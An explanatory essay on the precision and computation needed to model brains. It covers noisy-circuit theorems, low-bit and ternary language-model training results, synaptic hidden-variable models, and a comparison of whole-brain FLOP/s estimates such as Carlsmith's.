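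This step increases the share of wrong wires, so a restoring stage has to follow. In one version, the designer splits each wire into three, shuffles the copies, and feeds them in threes to gates that output the majority value. If a fraction a of the wires is wrong, the new fraction is

ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3a² − 2a³).

With ε = 1%, repeated restoration reduces an initial 10% of wrong wires to 3.7%, then 1.4%, then 1.1%. With ε = 20%, the same 10% rises to 22%, then 27%, and approaches 50%, where the bundle carries no information. The threshold between these two outcomes is ε = 1/6.

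The threshold depends on the type of gate. For NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1, von Neumann put it at about 1%. William Evans and Nicholas Pippenger later proved that the exact threshold is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, for circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) relates this result to Gaussian noise in analog NAND gates and finds that these gates can also compute reliably below a certain noise level.

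The method requires an enormous number of parts. Von Neumann calculated that for NAND gates with ε = 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives the wrong result 2.7% of the time. The probability falls to 1.6e-10 with 10,000 wires and 2.8e-19 with 20,000. With N wires per bundle, each original gate becomes 3N gates, including those for restoration, so 10,000 wires require 30,000 gates for each original one.

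Because the error falls exponentially with the bundle width N, doubling the width from 10,000 to 20,000 wires allows a computation several hundred million times as long. A circuit of m gates therefore needs at most a number of noisy gates proportional to m × log(m). Dobrushin and Ortyukov rigorously proved this upper bound in 1977. They also argued that some functions, such as parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd), can't avoid the logarithmic factor. Their proof of this had gaps, which other researchers later repaired. In 1985, however, Pippenger showed that for almost all functions of bits, noisy circuits need only a constant factor more gates than noiseless ones.

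Replication can't make the output perfectly reliable. Maass and Orponen point out that a large deviation from the average always has some small probability, and that the output can't be more reliable than the last gate.

A computer's gates almost never fail, so a simulator could replace each bundle with one bit. As with averaging, this would save operations only if the brain contained large groups of true copies.

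### Applying the theorems to brains

Simulating a noisy neuron doesn't require infinite precision, even for computations of unlimited length. Suppose a program simulates a neuron with c = 0.05, so that the effects of earlier errors shrink by 5% per step. If rounding shifts the neuron's value by at most 1/800 of the noise's standard deviation, it changes the probability of any outcome in the next step by at most about 0.05 percentage points. The total error then never exceeds 0.05/0.05 = 1 percentage point. A fixed number of bits is therefore enough for any number of steps, whereas without noise the precision needed to guarantee accuracy grew with the number of steps.

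The theorems don't determine a number of FLOP/s. Maass and Orponen's proof gives an upper limit on the number of states in an equivalent finite machine, but the number of states is a poor guide to the amount of computation. A hundred neurons that are each either on or off have 2^100 possible states, yet a computer can store the current state in 100 bits. The number of operations it needs to compute the next state depends on the rules that connect the neurons.

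The limits on memory are also much weaker in practice than they sound, because they apply to strings of unlimited length. In the example of the neuron that stores one bit, halving the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 0.05 extends the memory from 20 minutes to more than a trillion years. The guarantee also weakens rapidly as the network grows. If each neuron has independent noise with c = 0.5, a network of 100 neurons is guaranteed a c of only 0.5^100, or about 8e-31. Maass and Sontag's theorem then allows the beginning of the input to matter for around 1e30 steps, so it doesn't imply that a person can't remember whether a sequence began with 0.

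People can also use external memory. Someone with pencil and paper can check whether a string is 5,000 zeros followed by 5,000 ones, and could check much longer strings with more paper. The theorems apply only to a network without external memory.

Some researchers still think brains may be able to compute things a Turing machine can't. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, argues that a natural model of neural computing can do this, and Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014), in *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, make a similar claim for networks whose weights and connections change over time. Those changes could in principle supply information that isn't in the initial weights. But a computer can reproduce any changes that follow a computable rule, and changes that don't follow one would still need a source of uncomputable information.

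Siegelmann and Sontag acknowledged in 1994 that their work might be irrelevant to human cognition, because researchers often take neurons to be low-precision devices. They also suggested that limited precision might be a limitation of observers and not of the neurons. This is reasonable for some measurements, since part of what an experimenter records as noise may be a response to unknown inputs. The suggestion doesn't apply to thermal motion or random vesicle release, which disturb the signal before it reaches the next neuron, whether or not anyone is measuring it.

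## What low-precision artificial networks show

The theorems on noisy networks show that a finite number of bits is enough, but not how many bits a network needs to do something useful. Engineers can measure that number in artificial networks by running them at different bit widths and comparing the results. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

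### Rounding weights, activations and gradients

An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs, called activations, by its weights and adds the products. Quantization restricts these numbers to a small set of allowed values. Take a neuron with the weights

0.42, −0.17, 0.04, −0.29

and the activations

1.27, 0.504, 0.8, 0.296.

The exact sum is 0.394. To store the activations as 8-bit integers, a program can divide them by 0.01, so that the largest becomes 127, the top of the range. The scaled activations round to 127, 50, 80 and 30.

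A common 4-bit format has the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Dividing the weights by 0.07 turns the largest into 6, and the others round to −2, 0.5 and −4. The sum is

(6 × 127 − 2 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 − 4 × 30) × 0.07 × 0.01 = 0.407,

which is 3% too high.

Ternary weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Dividing the weights by their average size, 0.23, and rounding to the nearest allowed value gives 1, −1, 0 and −1. The sum becomes

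(127 − 50 − 30) × 0.23 × 0.01 = 0.108,

barely a quarter of the correct value. Rounding a finished network to three values can therefore ruin it, although training may find other weights that work well in ternary form. Ternary weights also make most of the multiplications unnecessary, because the program only adds, subtracts or skips each activation.

Training needs a third kind of number, the gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if a weight changed slightly. If a gradient is 0.7 in the units of the 4-bit format, it rounds to 0.5, the nearest allowed value, so a thousand such gradients add up to 500 instead of 700. Stochastic rounding would make the total correct on average.

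### How a network learns ternary weights

If each training step should add 0.003 to the third weight, which starts at 0.04, a network that stored only ternary values would lose every change to rounding. The training program therefore keeps a high-precision master copy of each weight. At every step it rounds the master weights, runs the network with the rounded ones, and applies the resulting changes to the master copy. After about 25 steps, the master copy of the third weight reaches 0.115, half of the 0.23 scale, and starts to round to 1 instead of 0.

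Rounding also makes the true gradient zero, because a tiny change in a master weight usually leaves the rounded weight the same. A zero gradient gives no direction for learning. The straight-through estimator, which *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) credits to a 2013 paper by Bengio, Léonard and Courville, computes the gradient for the rounded weight and applies it to the master weight as if there were no rounding. This is mathematically wrong but works well in practice.

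In 2015, BinaryConnect trained image classifiers with weights of −1 and 1, using a high-precision master copy of the weights during training. Binarized neural networks soon made the activations binary too, which reduces each multiplication to one logic gate. In 2016, XNOR-Net applied both ideas to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but lost accuracy when weights and activations were both binary.

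### Ternary language models

A ternary weight has three possible values, so it can store at most log2(3) ≈ 1.58 bits. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) introduced BitNet b1.58, a family of language models with ternary weights and 8-bit activations. At 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), the ternary model performed about as well as a conventional one of the same size.

*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger training run, with 2 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. The weights were ternary and the activations had 8 bits, while the master copy of the weights had 16. Ma and colleagues compared the finished model with five 16-bit models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The BitNet model averaged 54.2, close to the 55.2 of the best competitor, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and well above the other four, which scored between 42 and 49. Excluding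 the table that converts tokens to numbers, its weights take up 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 2.6 for Qwen2.5.

BitNet and Qwen2.5 differ in more than precision. BitNet has about a third more parameters, but it was trained on less than a quarter as many tokens, and on different data. *TernaryLM* (2026) reports a controlled comparison, in which a ternary and a 32-bit network had the same architecture and were trained on the same small dataset. *TernaryLM* emphasizes that the ternary network overfitted less, but that network predicted new text much worse, with a perplexity of 58.4 compared with 28.3 for the 32-bit network. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty, so this is a difference of about one bit per token. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), a survey of networks for small devices, also describes a significant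 loss of accuracy below 8 bits, especially for complex tasks. Ternary weights therefore seem to work much better in some settings than in others, and one successful model doesn't show that they preserve accuracy in general.

The results also depend on whether the network can adapt. On a set of 11 benchmarks, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.8 after conversion to ternary weights, while BitNet, a quarter of its size, scored 60.7. The adaptation can come late, however. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes ternary models made by continuing to train existing ones, with about 10% of the tokens that BitNet needed. The version with 1 billion parameters scored 60.8 on a test of school mathematics, compared with 58.6 for BitNet, while the one with half a billion scored only 25.6. (The 10% probably leaves out the tokens used to train the original models.)

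*Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* cites a similar result from the ParetoQ study, in which spending about 90% of training at full precision worked better than using few bits from the start. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that the best share of training to do at low precision grows with the total amount of computation. Developers have since made larger ternary models, and *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) lists one with 20 billion parameters.

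### Training with 4-bit multiplications

BitNet's training used coarse weights but kept the gradients at higher precision. NVIDIA did most of the multiplications in training, including those with gradients, in a 4-bit format called NVFP4. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares 4-bit and 8-bit training of a model with 12 billion parameters. The 4-bit model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) was less than 1% higher for most of the training and just over 1.5% higher near the end. The two models scored nearly the same on most tasks, though the 4-bit model was about 3 points worse at programming. Both models used 16-bit arithmetic for these tests, so the scores measure the effect of training in 4 bits, not of running a model in 4 bits.

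A 1% gap in loss can take much more training to close. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in another 4-bit format had a loss about one percentage point worse than with NVFP4, and it needed 36% more training tokens to catch up.

Later work narrowed the gap. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined several rounding methods and compared the results with 16-bit training. They found that gradients benefit most from rounding that is correct on average. They also warn that short tests can mislead, because the methods' ranking settled only after well over 150 billion tokens.

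NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger 4-bit run. A full 16-bit run for comparison would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA copied the partly trained model at three points, switched the copies to 16 bits and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This probably understates the gap between 4-bit and full 16-bit training, because the copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits. However, NVIDIA cites earlier evidence that such a switch closes most of that gap.

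| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Main bit widths | Gap | Kept at higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 2 billion | 4 trillion | ternary weights, 8-bit activations | 1 point below the best 16-bit competitor | master weights |
| NVIDIA's first NVFP4 model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 4 | loss 1 to 1.5% above 8-bit training | 16% of linear layers, attention, embeddings, master weights, gradient sums |
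| Agrusa and colleagues, dense model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4 | under 1.2% above 16-bit training | last 15% of the network |
| Agrusa and colleagues, sparse model | 30 billion, 3 billion active per token | 1 trillion | 4 | under 0.81% above 16-bit training | last 15% of the network |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion, 55 billion active per token | 20 trillion | 4 | under 0.4% above 16-bit copies | last 15% of the network, attention, embeddings, gradient sums |

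### Trading bits for parameters

If fewer bits make a network worse, more parameters might make up for it. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured this exchange rate by training 465 language models at different widths. They describe the loss as

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D^β + E,

where D is the number of training tokens and N_eff is an effective number of parameters:

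N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv)).

N is the actual number of parameters. The three P's are the bit widths of the weights, the activations and the attention cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

Kumar and colleagues assume that computation grows in proportion to the number of bits, and conclude that 7 to 8 bits are best. The table shows how many effective parameters a fixed amount of computation per token can support, relative to one actual parameter at 16 bits. It uses γ = 4 for all three parts, which puts the optimum at 7.6 bits. The last column instead assumes that computation grows with the square of the bit width, as the number of bit-operations in a multiplication does.

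| Bits | Effective share of each parameter | Effective parameters, cost proportional to bits | Effective parameters, cost proportional to bits squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 1.29 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 3.9 |

Counting in bit-operations therefore lowers the optimum from between 7 and 8 bits to about 3. That is at the low end of the 3-to-12-bit range in which Kumar and colleagues trained their models, most of which had 220 million parameters or fewer.

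Better training methods also lower the optimal number of bits. *QuEST* (2025) trained networks stably even with 1-bit weights and activations, and found that 4 bits gave the best trade-off, slightly ahead of 3. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) put the optimum between 4 and 8 bits for 0.1 trillion to 100 trillion training tokens. When memory is the constraint instead of computation, even fewer bits are best. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) found that the best use of 8 gigabytes is 2-bit weights with evenly spaced values, or 1-bit weights with values chosen to fit the weights' distribution. Kumar's optimum therefore reflects the rounding methods of 2024 more than any basic limit on networks.

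Kumar and colleagues have a separate formula for rounding a network only after training:

extra loss = C × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × e^(−P/γ).

According to this formula, each bit removed multiplies the extra loss by the same factor, and more training data increases that extra loss. The proposed explanation is that a longer-trained network stores more information in its weights, so rounding destroys more of it. If this were true of brains, a lifetime of learning would make synapses less tolerant of imprecision.

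Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found a different cause in the learning rate, the size of each weight change, which usually falls towards zero at the end of training. In one model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from rounding stayed roughly constant over about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. They also trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and all had similar rounding errors once the learning rate had fallen. Kumar's experiments changed the amount of data and the learning-rate schedule together. The amount of data may still have some effect, but Kumar's results are now weak evidence that more knowledge requires more precise weights.

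### Running, learning and adding up

These results suggest that running a trained network takes few bits, while learning and long sums take more. The first claim holds up well for large models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the 16-bit and 4-bit forms of one model on 13 benchmarks. The 4-bit version scored 0.2 points lower on average, with differences ranging from 2.4 points lower to 1.9 points higher. Scores drop more in smaller models. Rounding Qwen2.5 1.5B to 4 bits lowered its average on three benchmarks from 55.7 to about 52.

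NVIDIA's models learned from 4-bit gradients, so the claim about learning needs correcting. In the 2025 model, the values kept at 32 bits were mostly those that accumulate: the master weights (the sums of all past changes), the gradient totals, and the optimizer's running averages. The chips also add up the products of 4-bit numbers at higher precision.

NVIDIA accidentally tested the effect of low precision while training Nemotron 3 Ultra. To save time, it reduced the precision of one gradient sum, for the output layer, from 32 bits to 16. After about 8 trillion tokens the loss began to rise, and restoring the 32-bit sum fixed the problem. The 16-bit format has only 7 bits for the digits after the leading 1, so small additions to a large sum are lost in rounding, as the leak was in the 8-bit voltage. NVIDIA concluded that this had erased the small contributions from one part of the model.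 A second failure, at 16 trillion tokens, continued after a switch to 16 bits, so low precision probably didn't cause it.

Rounding can undo learning even after training has finished. According to the full title of *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026), exporting ternary models can revert most of the weight changes made at a low learning rate. This is probably because such training moves many master weights only just past a rounding threshold, and storing them in a 16-bit format moves them back across it.

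A network can need precision for reasons other than accumulation. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model, training failed after 300 billion tokens, even with their best rounding methods. They suspect that the final layers have to represent something 4 bits can't express. Low precision is therefore adequate for most, but not all, of a network's multiplications.

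### Bits stored and bits of width

A network may store much less information than the bit width of its weights allows. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that language models hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and that rounding the weights to 8 bits doesn't reduce this. In 2025, Morris and colleagues measured how much random data a model can memorize and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. Both figures are far below the 16 or 32 bits that each weight occupied during training.

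A ternary model can't reach either figure, because each of its weights can hold at most 1.58 bits. To match the storage of a conventional model that holds 2 bits per parameter, it would need at least 26% more parameters. BitNet's results are consistent with such a limit. It did slightly better than Qwen2.5 at school mathematics but worse at general knowledge, scoring 53 to Qwen2.5's 60 on a broad exam and 34 to its 38 on trivia. The difference in training data could also explain these results.

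The 3 to 4 bits estimated for hippocampal synapses are close to Morris's figure, but they describe what an observer could distinguish rather than what the network can reproduce. In the Hopfield network, the two measures differed by a factor of about thirty.

### Spiking networks with coarse weights

Spiking networks resemble the brain more closely, and they too can work with coarse weights. In 2012, Pfeil and colleagues studied a chip whose 4-bit synapses learn from the timing of spikes, and found 4 bits sufficient for their test network. *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution* (2021) examined fixed-weight networks that resemble small pieces of cortex. Coarse weights preserved the networks' firing statistics if they kept the mean and variance of each neuron's total input the same, but careless rounding distorted those statistics.

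One bit per weight can be enough to preserve a neuron's mean input and the variance of its voltage. For example, a third of a neuron's synapses might have a weight of 0.05 mV, a third 0.10 mV and a third 0.15 mV. If spikes arrive at random, the variance depends on the average squared weight. Giving every synapse 0.10 mV preserves the mean but reduces the variance by 14%. Giving half the synapses 0.059 mV and half 0.141 mV preserves both. But this doesn't show that the network still performs a task, which may depend on which synapse has which weight.

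### Synapses with hidden variables

Coarse weights are a much greater handicap when a network has to learn while it runs, as a brain does. In *Efficient online learning with low-precision synaptic variables*, Benna and Fusi analyse synapses that store a continuous stream of new memories, each of which partly overwrites the old ones. They measure a memory's strength as its signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise from other memories. Retrieval fails when this ratio falls below about 1.

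If a neuron has 10,000 binary synapses and each new memory sets a fraction q of them to the values that encode it, the memory starts with a strength of q × √10,000 = 100q, and each later memory reduces that strength by the fraction q. Synapses that change more readily (higher q) therefore record a memory more strongly but lose it sooner. If q is 0.5, the strength starts at 50 but falls below 1 after six more memories. If q is 0.027, it starts at only 2.7 but stays above 1 for about 36 more memories.

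In general, the capacity of binary synapses that learn this way grows at best with the square root of their number. If the network learns with precise weights and rounds them to binary values afterwards, the capacity grows in proportion to the number of synapses. The same contrast between learning and running appears in language models.

Benna and Fusi's solution is to give each synapse several hidden variables that change at different speeds, while its visible weight stays coarse. One design uses a counter with seven groups of two bits. Strengthening events add one to the counter and weakening events subtract one. The first group changes at every event, and each later group changes only when the one before it overflows or underflows, so the slower groups preserve old memories while the faster ones record new ones. An extra bit for each group records whether the group was rising or falling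 when it last crossed its midpoint. The weight is the sum of these seven direction bits, each +1 or −1, so it has only eight possible values.

With hidden variables, memory capacity can grow almost in proportion to the number of synapses N, as N / log(N). For 10,000 synapses, this is about 1,000 memories, ignoring constant factors. The seven-group design needs 21 bits per synapse, compared with 56 for a simpler design and 35 for a digital version of Benna and Fusi's earlier biological model. Measuring the visible weight would reveal only 3 bits.

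### From artificial networks to brains

Language models can write programs and solve mathematical problems with weights of 4 bits or fewer, so complex behaviour doesn't require precise weights. But these networks have advantages that a brain may lack.

A network can make up for coarse weights by using more of them. For example, five parallel ternary connections, each with a weight of 1, can replace a single weight of 5. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites proofs that networks with very few bits per weight can approximate certain classes of functions. A brain has plenty of synapses for this, about 1e14, or 180 times the number of parameters in Nemotron 3 Ultra. The extra weights wouldn't raise an estimate based on the reference tally, because the tally already counts the events at every synapse. They would matter for an estimate that took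 the bit width from a ternary network and the number of weights from a 16-bit one.

Artificial networks also add up their products almost exactly. Exact summation is a poor model of a dendrite, but this doesn't weaken the case for low precision in a digital model, which can use exact sums too. It does affect the count in bit-operations, because a sum of 4,096 8-bit activations can need 20 bits. Each ternary connection therefore takes about 20 one-bit steps.

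Rounding errors also differ from synaptic noise. A rounded weight is wrong by the same amount every time, so training can adjust the other weights to compensate, whereas a synapse that fails at random makes a new error with each spike. Low-bit networks are therefore good evidence about the precision of weights but weak evidence about unreliable transmission. Garg and colleagues' test of an image classifier with simulated thermal noise is more relevant to unreliable transmission.

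The most important difference is the high-precision master copy. Nobody has found a separate, precise copy of the weights in the brain, so whatever precision learning needs must come from the synapses themselves or from averaging over many of them. One possibility is that slow chemical processes in a synapse act as hidden variables like those of Benna and Fusi. A brain model that only has to run could then store 3 bits for each of 1e14 synapses, or 38 terabytes. A model that also has to learn might need 21 bits per synapse, or 263 terabytes, though it would update the hidden bits only when a synapse learns.

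## How the conversion changes estimates for the whole brain

Bit width determines how much memory a brain model needs, but most whole-brain estimates are in operations per second, which depend mainly on other choices. The reference tally of 1e14 synaptic events per second can convert to anywhere from 1e13 to 1e21 operations per second, even with the same number of synapses and the same firing rate.

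### One choice at a time

The simplest conversion counts each event as one addition. Each row of the table changes one part of this conversion. The rows with neuron models use 1e11 neurons, the rounded figure in Carlsmith's calculations.

| Change | Calculation | Operations per second | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge similar neurons, for a tenfold saving | 1e14 / 10 | 1e13 | 0.1 |
| Count only events that release transmitter | 1e14 × 0.2 | 2e13 | 0.2 |
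| None: one addition per event | 1e14 × 1 | 1e14 | 1 |
| Add Izhikevich's neuron model | 1e14 + 1e11 × 13,000 | 1.4e15 | 14 |
| Charge 40 FLOP per event | 1e14 × 40 | 4e15 | 40 |
| Update 1e14 synapses every millisecond | 1e14 × 1,000 | 1e17 | 1,000 |
| Add Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 1e14 + 1e11 × 1.2e6 | 1.2e17 | 1,200 |
| Add a seven-layer network for each neuron | 1e14 + 1e11 × 1e10 | 1e21 | 10 million |

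The neuron model and how often the program updates its variables affect the estimate most. Either can raise it by three orders of magnitude, and the most detailed neuron model raises it by seven. The arithmetic per event changes the estimate by about one and a half orders of magnitude, and averaging changes it by about one. Release failures change it by less than one, so they matter less than the tenfold uncertainty in the reference tally.

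Multiplying these factors together is usually a mistake. For example, a program that updates every synapse each millisecond needs 2 FLOP per update, or 2e17 in total. Applying the 40 FLOP per event to every update would give 4e18, which is too high because the 40 FLOP already cover 20 samples at 2 FLOP each.

A neuron model's operations add to the total instead of multiplying it, so with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, going from 1 to 40 FLOP per event raises the total by only 3%, and leaving out failed releases lowers it by less than 0.1%. This reduction can't be combined with the one from storing only a group's average activity, because a model that stores only averages has no individual releases to count.

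### What bit width changes

Narrower numbers reduce the logic and memory that the additions require, but not the number of additions. The next table applies different widths to the reference tally, with one integer operation per event and 1e14 synapses.

| Bits per number | Operations per second | Bit-operations per second, additions | Bit-operations per second, multiplications | Memory for the weights |
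|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1e14 | 4e14 | 1.6e15 | 50 terabytes |
| 8 | 1e14 | 8e14 | 6.4e15 | 100 terabytes |
| 16 | 1e14 | 1.6e15 | 2.6e16 | 200 terabytes |
| 32 | 1e14 | 3.2e15 | 1.0e17 | 400 terabytes |

Going from 32 bits to 4 therefore cuts memory by a factor of 8 and the logic needed for multiplication by a factor of 64. Real chips also become more efficient at lower precision. Sharma lists the peak efficiency of NVIDIA's B200, an AI processor, as about 4e12 operations per joule at 16 bits and 4e13 at 4 bits. This tenfold gain is between the 4-fold reduction in bit-operations for addition and the 16-fold reduction for multiplication.

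Width also determines how much data a program has to move. A B200 chip, which draws about a kilowatt, has a peak speed of about 4e15 operations per second at 16 bits, 40 times the reference tally. But its memory delivers only about 8 terabytes per second. Reading one 8-bit weight for every synaptic event takes 100 terabytes per second, which is more than the memory of 12 such chips can deliver. This is consistent with Zanichelli and colleagues' view that memory capacity and the connections between processors, not raw processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. Halving the width of the weights could be more useful for such a simulation than halving the number of operations.

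### Carlsmith's budget

Carlsmith divides the computation into standard signaling between neurons, learning, and everything else, such as signaling by glia. Standard signaling consists of synaptic transmission and the process that determines whether each neuron fires. For transmission, he multiplies 1e13 to 1e15 events per second by 1 to 100 FLOP per event, which gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The upper figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 and allows for unknown mechanisms.

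Joe Carlsmith finds it plausible that his range for synaptic transmission, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, also covers firing decisions and learning, and that the remaining processes add little. His best guess is about 1e15 FLOP/s. He thinks this is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required below 10%.

The low end of the range requires very simple neuron models as well as synapses that take few operations. Izhikevich's neuron model alone takes more than 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. To get firing decisions down to 1e13 FLOP/s, Carlsmith has to use the rectifier from artificial networks, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, and update it only once every 10 ms.

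Carlsmith's 1e15 is also best read as a count of operations with different bit widths. He guesses that 8 bits are adequate for synaptic transmission but doesn't specify the precision of the other operations. Firing decisions probably need more bits, since a voltage stored in 8 bits can fail to decay.

### Why the budget may be too low

Updating every synapse each millisecond could raise Carlsmith's estimate by a few orders of magnitude. If neurons fired at 10 Hz on average, the high-end estimate for transmission would rise tenfold. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he interviewed may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

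He considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the project, suggested a reason why they might add little computation. A dendrite is a branching tree, and each branch essentially applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its own inputs. If each addition counts as 1 FLOP and each nonlinear function as 10, one update of a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no branches takes 1,010 FLOP. With ten branches of 100 inputs each, whose outputs are then combined in the same way, it takes 1,120 FLOP, or 11% more.

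This argument works only if the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step. Carlsmith points out that his own estimate counts only the inputs that receive a spike. At 1 Hz, that is about one input per millisecond, so an update without branches takes 11 FLOP. Ten branches raise this to 121, and a hundred raise it to 1,111, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Because so few inputs are counted, nearly all of these operations go to the branches. Updating a branch only when its input changes could reduce the total, but this is harder if the effects of earlier spikes are still fading.

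The highest estimate comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London's seven-layer network. Modeling 1e11 neurons this way would take 1e21 to 2e21 FLOP/s, depending on whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one FLOP or two. Carlsmith didn't treat this estimate as strong evidence. The smaller model by Spieler and colleagues would lower the total to 2e18 FLOP/s, which is still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

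### Why the budget may be too high

Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger. He thinks a Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron is more than the brain's tasks require, partly because simpler models already predict some neurons well. In one study of the retina, a simple model's predictions correlated at 0.8 with real responses to a film, close to the correlation of 0.85 to 0.9 between repeated responses to the same film. In another study, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron. But he cautions that these successes may not be representative, since researchers publish the cases that work, and many of the experiments used isolated tissue or artificial inputs.

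A model may also be able to compute firing decisions less often. Paul Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over several time steps and then calculating all its spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar appears to go further by counting 1,200 FLOP, enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model for one millisecond, only when a neuron fires. At a firing rate of 1 Hz, this lowers the estimate for 1e11 neurons from 1.2e17 to 1.2e14 FLOP/s. The reduction is realistic only if the model can use far fewer FLOP to detect when a neuron is about to fire.

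Several experts argued that a neuron handles too few bits to need much computation. By a rough method Carlsmith describes, a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and might send about 10. But a small number of bits doesn't guarantee a small number of operations. Factoring RSA-240, a product of two primes that is about 800 bits long, took about 900 years of processor time. Neurons don't seem to be solving problems like this, but showing that they need little computation requires some account of what they do compute. Measurements of noise and precision can't provide that account, because they can be used to limit the number of different inputs and outputs but not the difficulty of computing the outputs from the inputs.

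### Levels of detail

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which would reproduce a brain's inner workings in a computer. They estimated the computing power it would need at different levels of detail. Carlsmith quotes these figures:

| What the model reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 |
| Spiking neural network | 1e18 |
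| Metabolome (the small molecules in each cell) | 1e25 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome. This is weak evidence, because the attendees weren't a random sample of neuroscientists. The two levels are also seven orders of magnitude apart, a larger gap than for all but one of the choices in the first table.

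Carlsmith notes that the figure for spiking networks doesn't match the method behind the rest of the list. That method would multiply 1e15 synapses by 10 FLOP per step and 1,000 steps per second, which gives 1e19 FLOP/s. Most of these operations would be for synapses that aren't receiving a spike. At a firing rate of 0.1 Hz, the synapses receive a total of 1e14 spikes per second, so counting 10 FLOP per spike would give 1e15 FLOP/s. Skipping the synapses that receive no spike in a given step can therefore reduce the estimate for a spiking network to that of a much coarser model.

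Sandberg calculated in 2016 that the brain's energy supply could support at most about 2e22 irreversible operations per second. Emulations at the last three levels would all need more than that. The extra operations at these molecular levels simulate the motion of molecules, which happens in the brain without any computation.

### Recent figures

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, a preprint, reach a much higher estimate of 6.24e18 FLOPS. They simulated small groups of neurons whose activity can settle into long repeating patterns, and they treat each pattern as a stored memory. They then estimate that a brain built from such groups could store about 7.5e18 bytes. To convert this into operations, they assume that the brain goes through its whole memory every 50 ms and that each operation involves three 64-bit numbers, two inputs and one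 output:

7.5e18 × 8 / (3 × 64 × 0.05) = 6.25e18 operations per second.

In this formula, lowering the bit width raises the estimated number of operations, which wrongly implies that a less precise brain does more computing. With 8-bit numbers, the estimate would rise to 5e19.

The storage figure of 7.5e18 bytes is an even bigger problem. It requires neurons to distinguish moments one Planck time (5.4e-44 seconds) apart, but the timing of real spikes can vary by about a millisecond. Divided among the 4.3e14 synapses that Ma and Guo assume, it comes to about 140,000 bits per synapse. Their conservative figure of 8.24e15 bytes still comes to about 150 bits per synapse, while measurements of synapse sizes suggest fewer than 5.

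A second method in the same preprint is closer to the usual approach. It counts 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, roughly one for each synapse on the neuron, and gives 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOPS. But it assumes that every neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, the maximum its recovery time allows. Lennie's energy figures rule out average rates close to this. At one spike per second, the method gives 8.6e13 to 8.6e14 FLOPS, a range that includes the reference tally.

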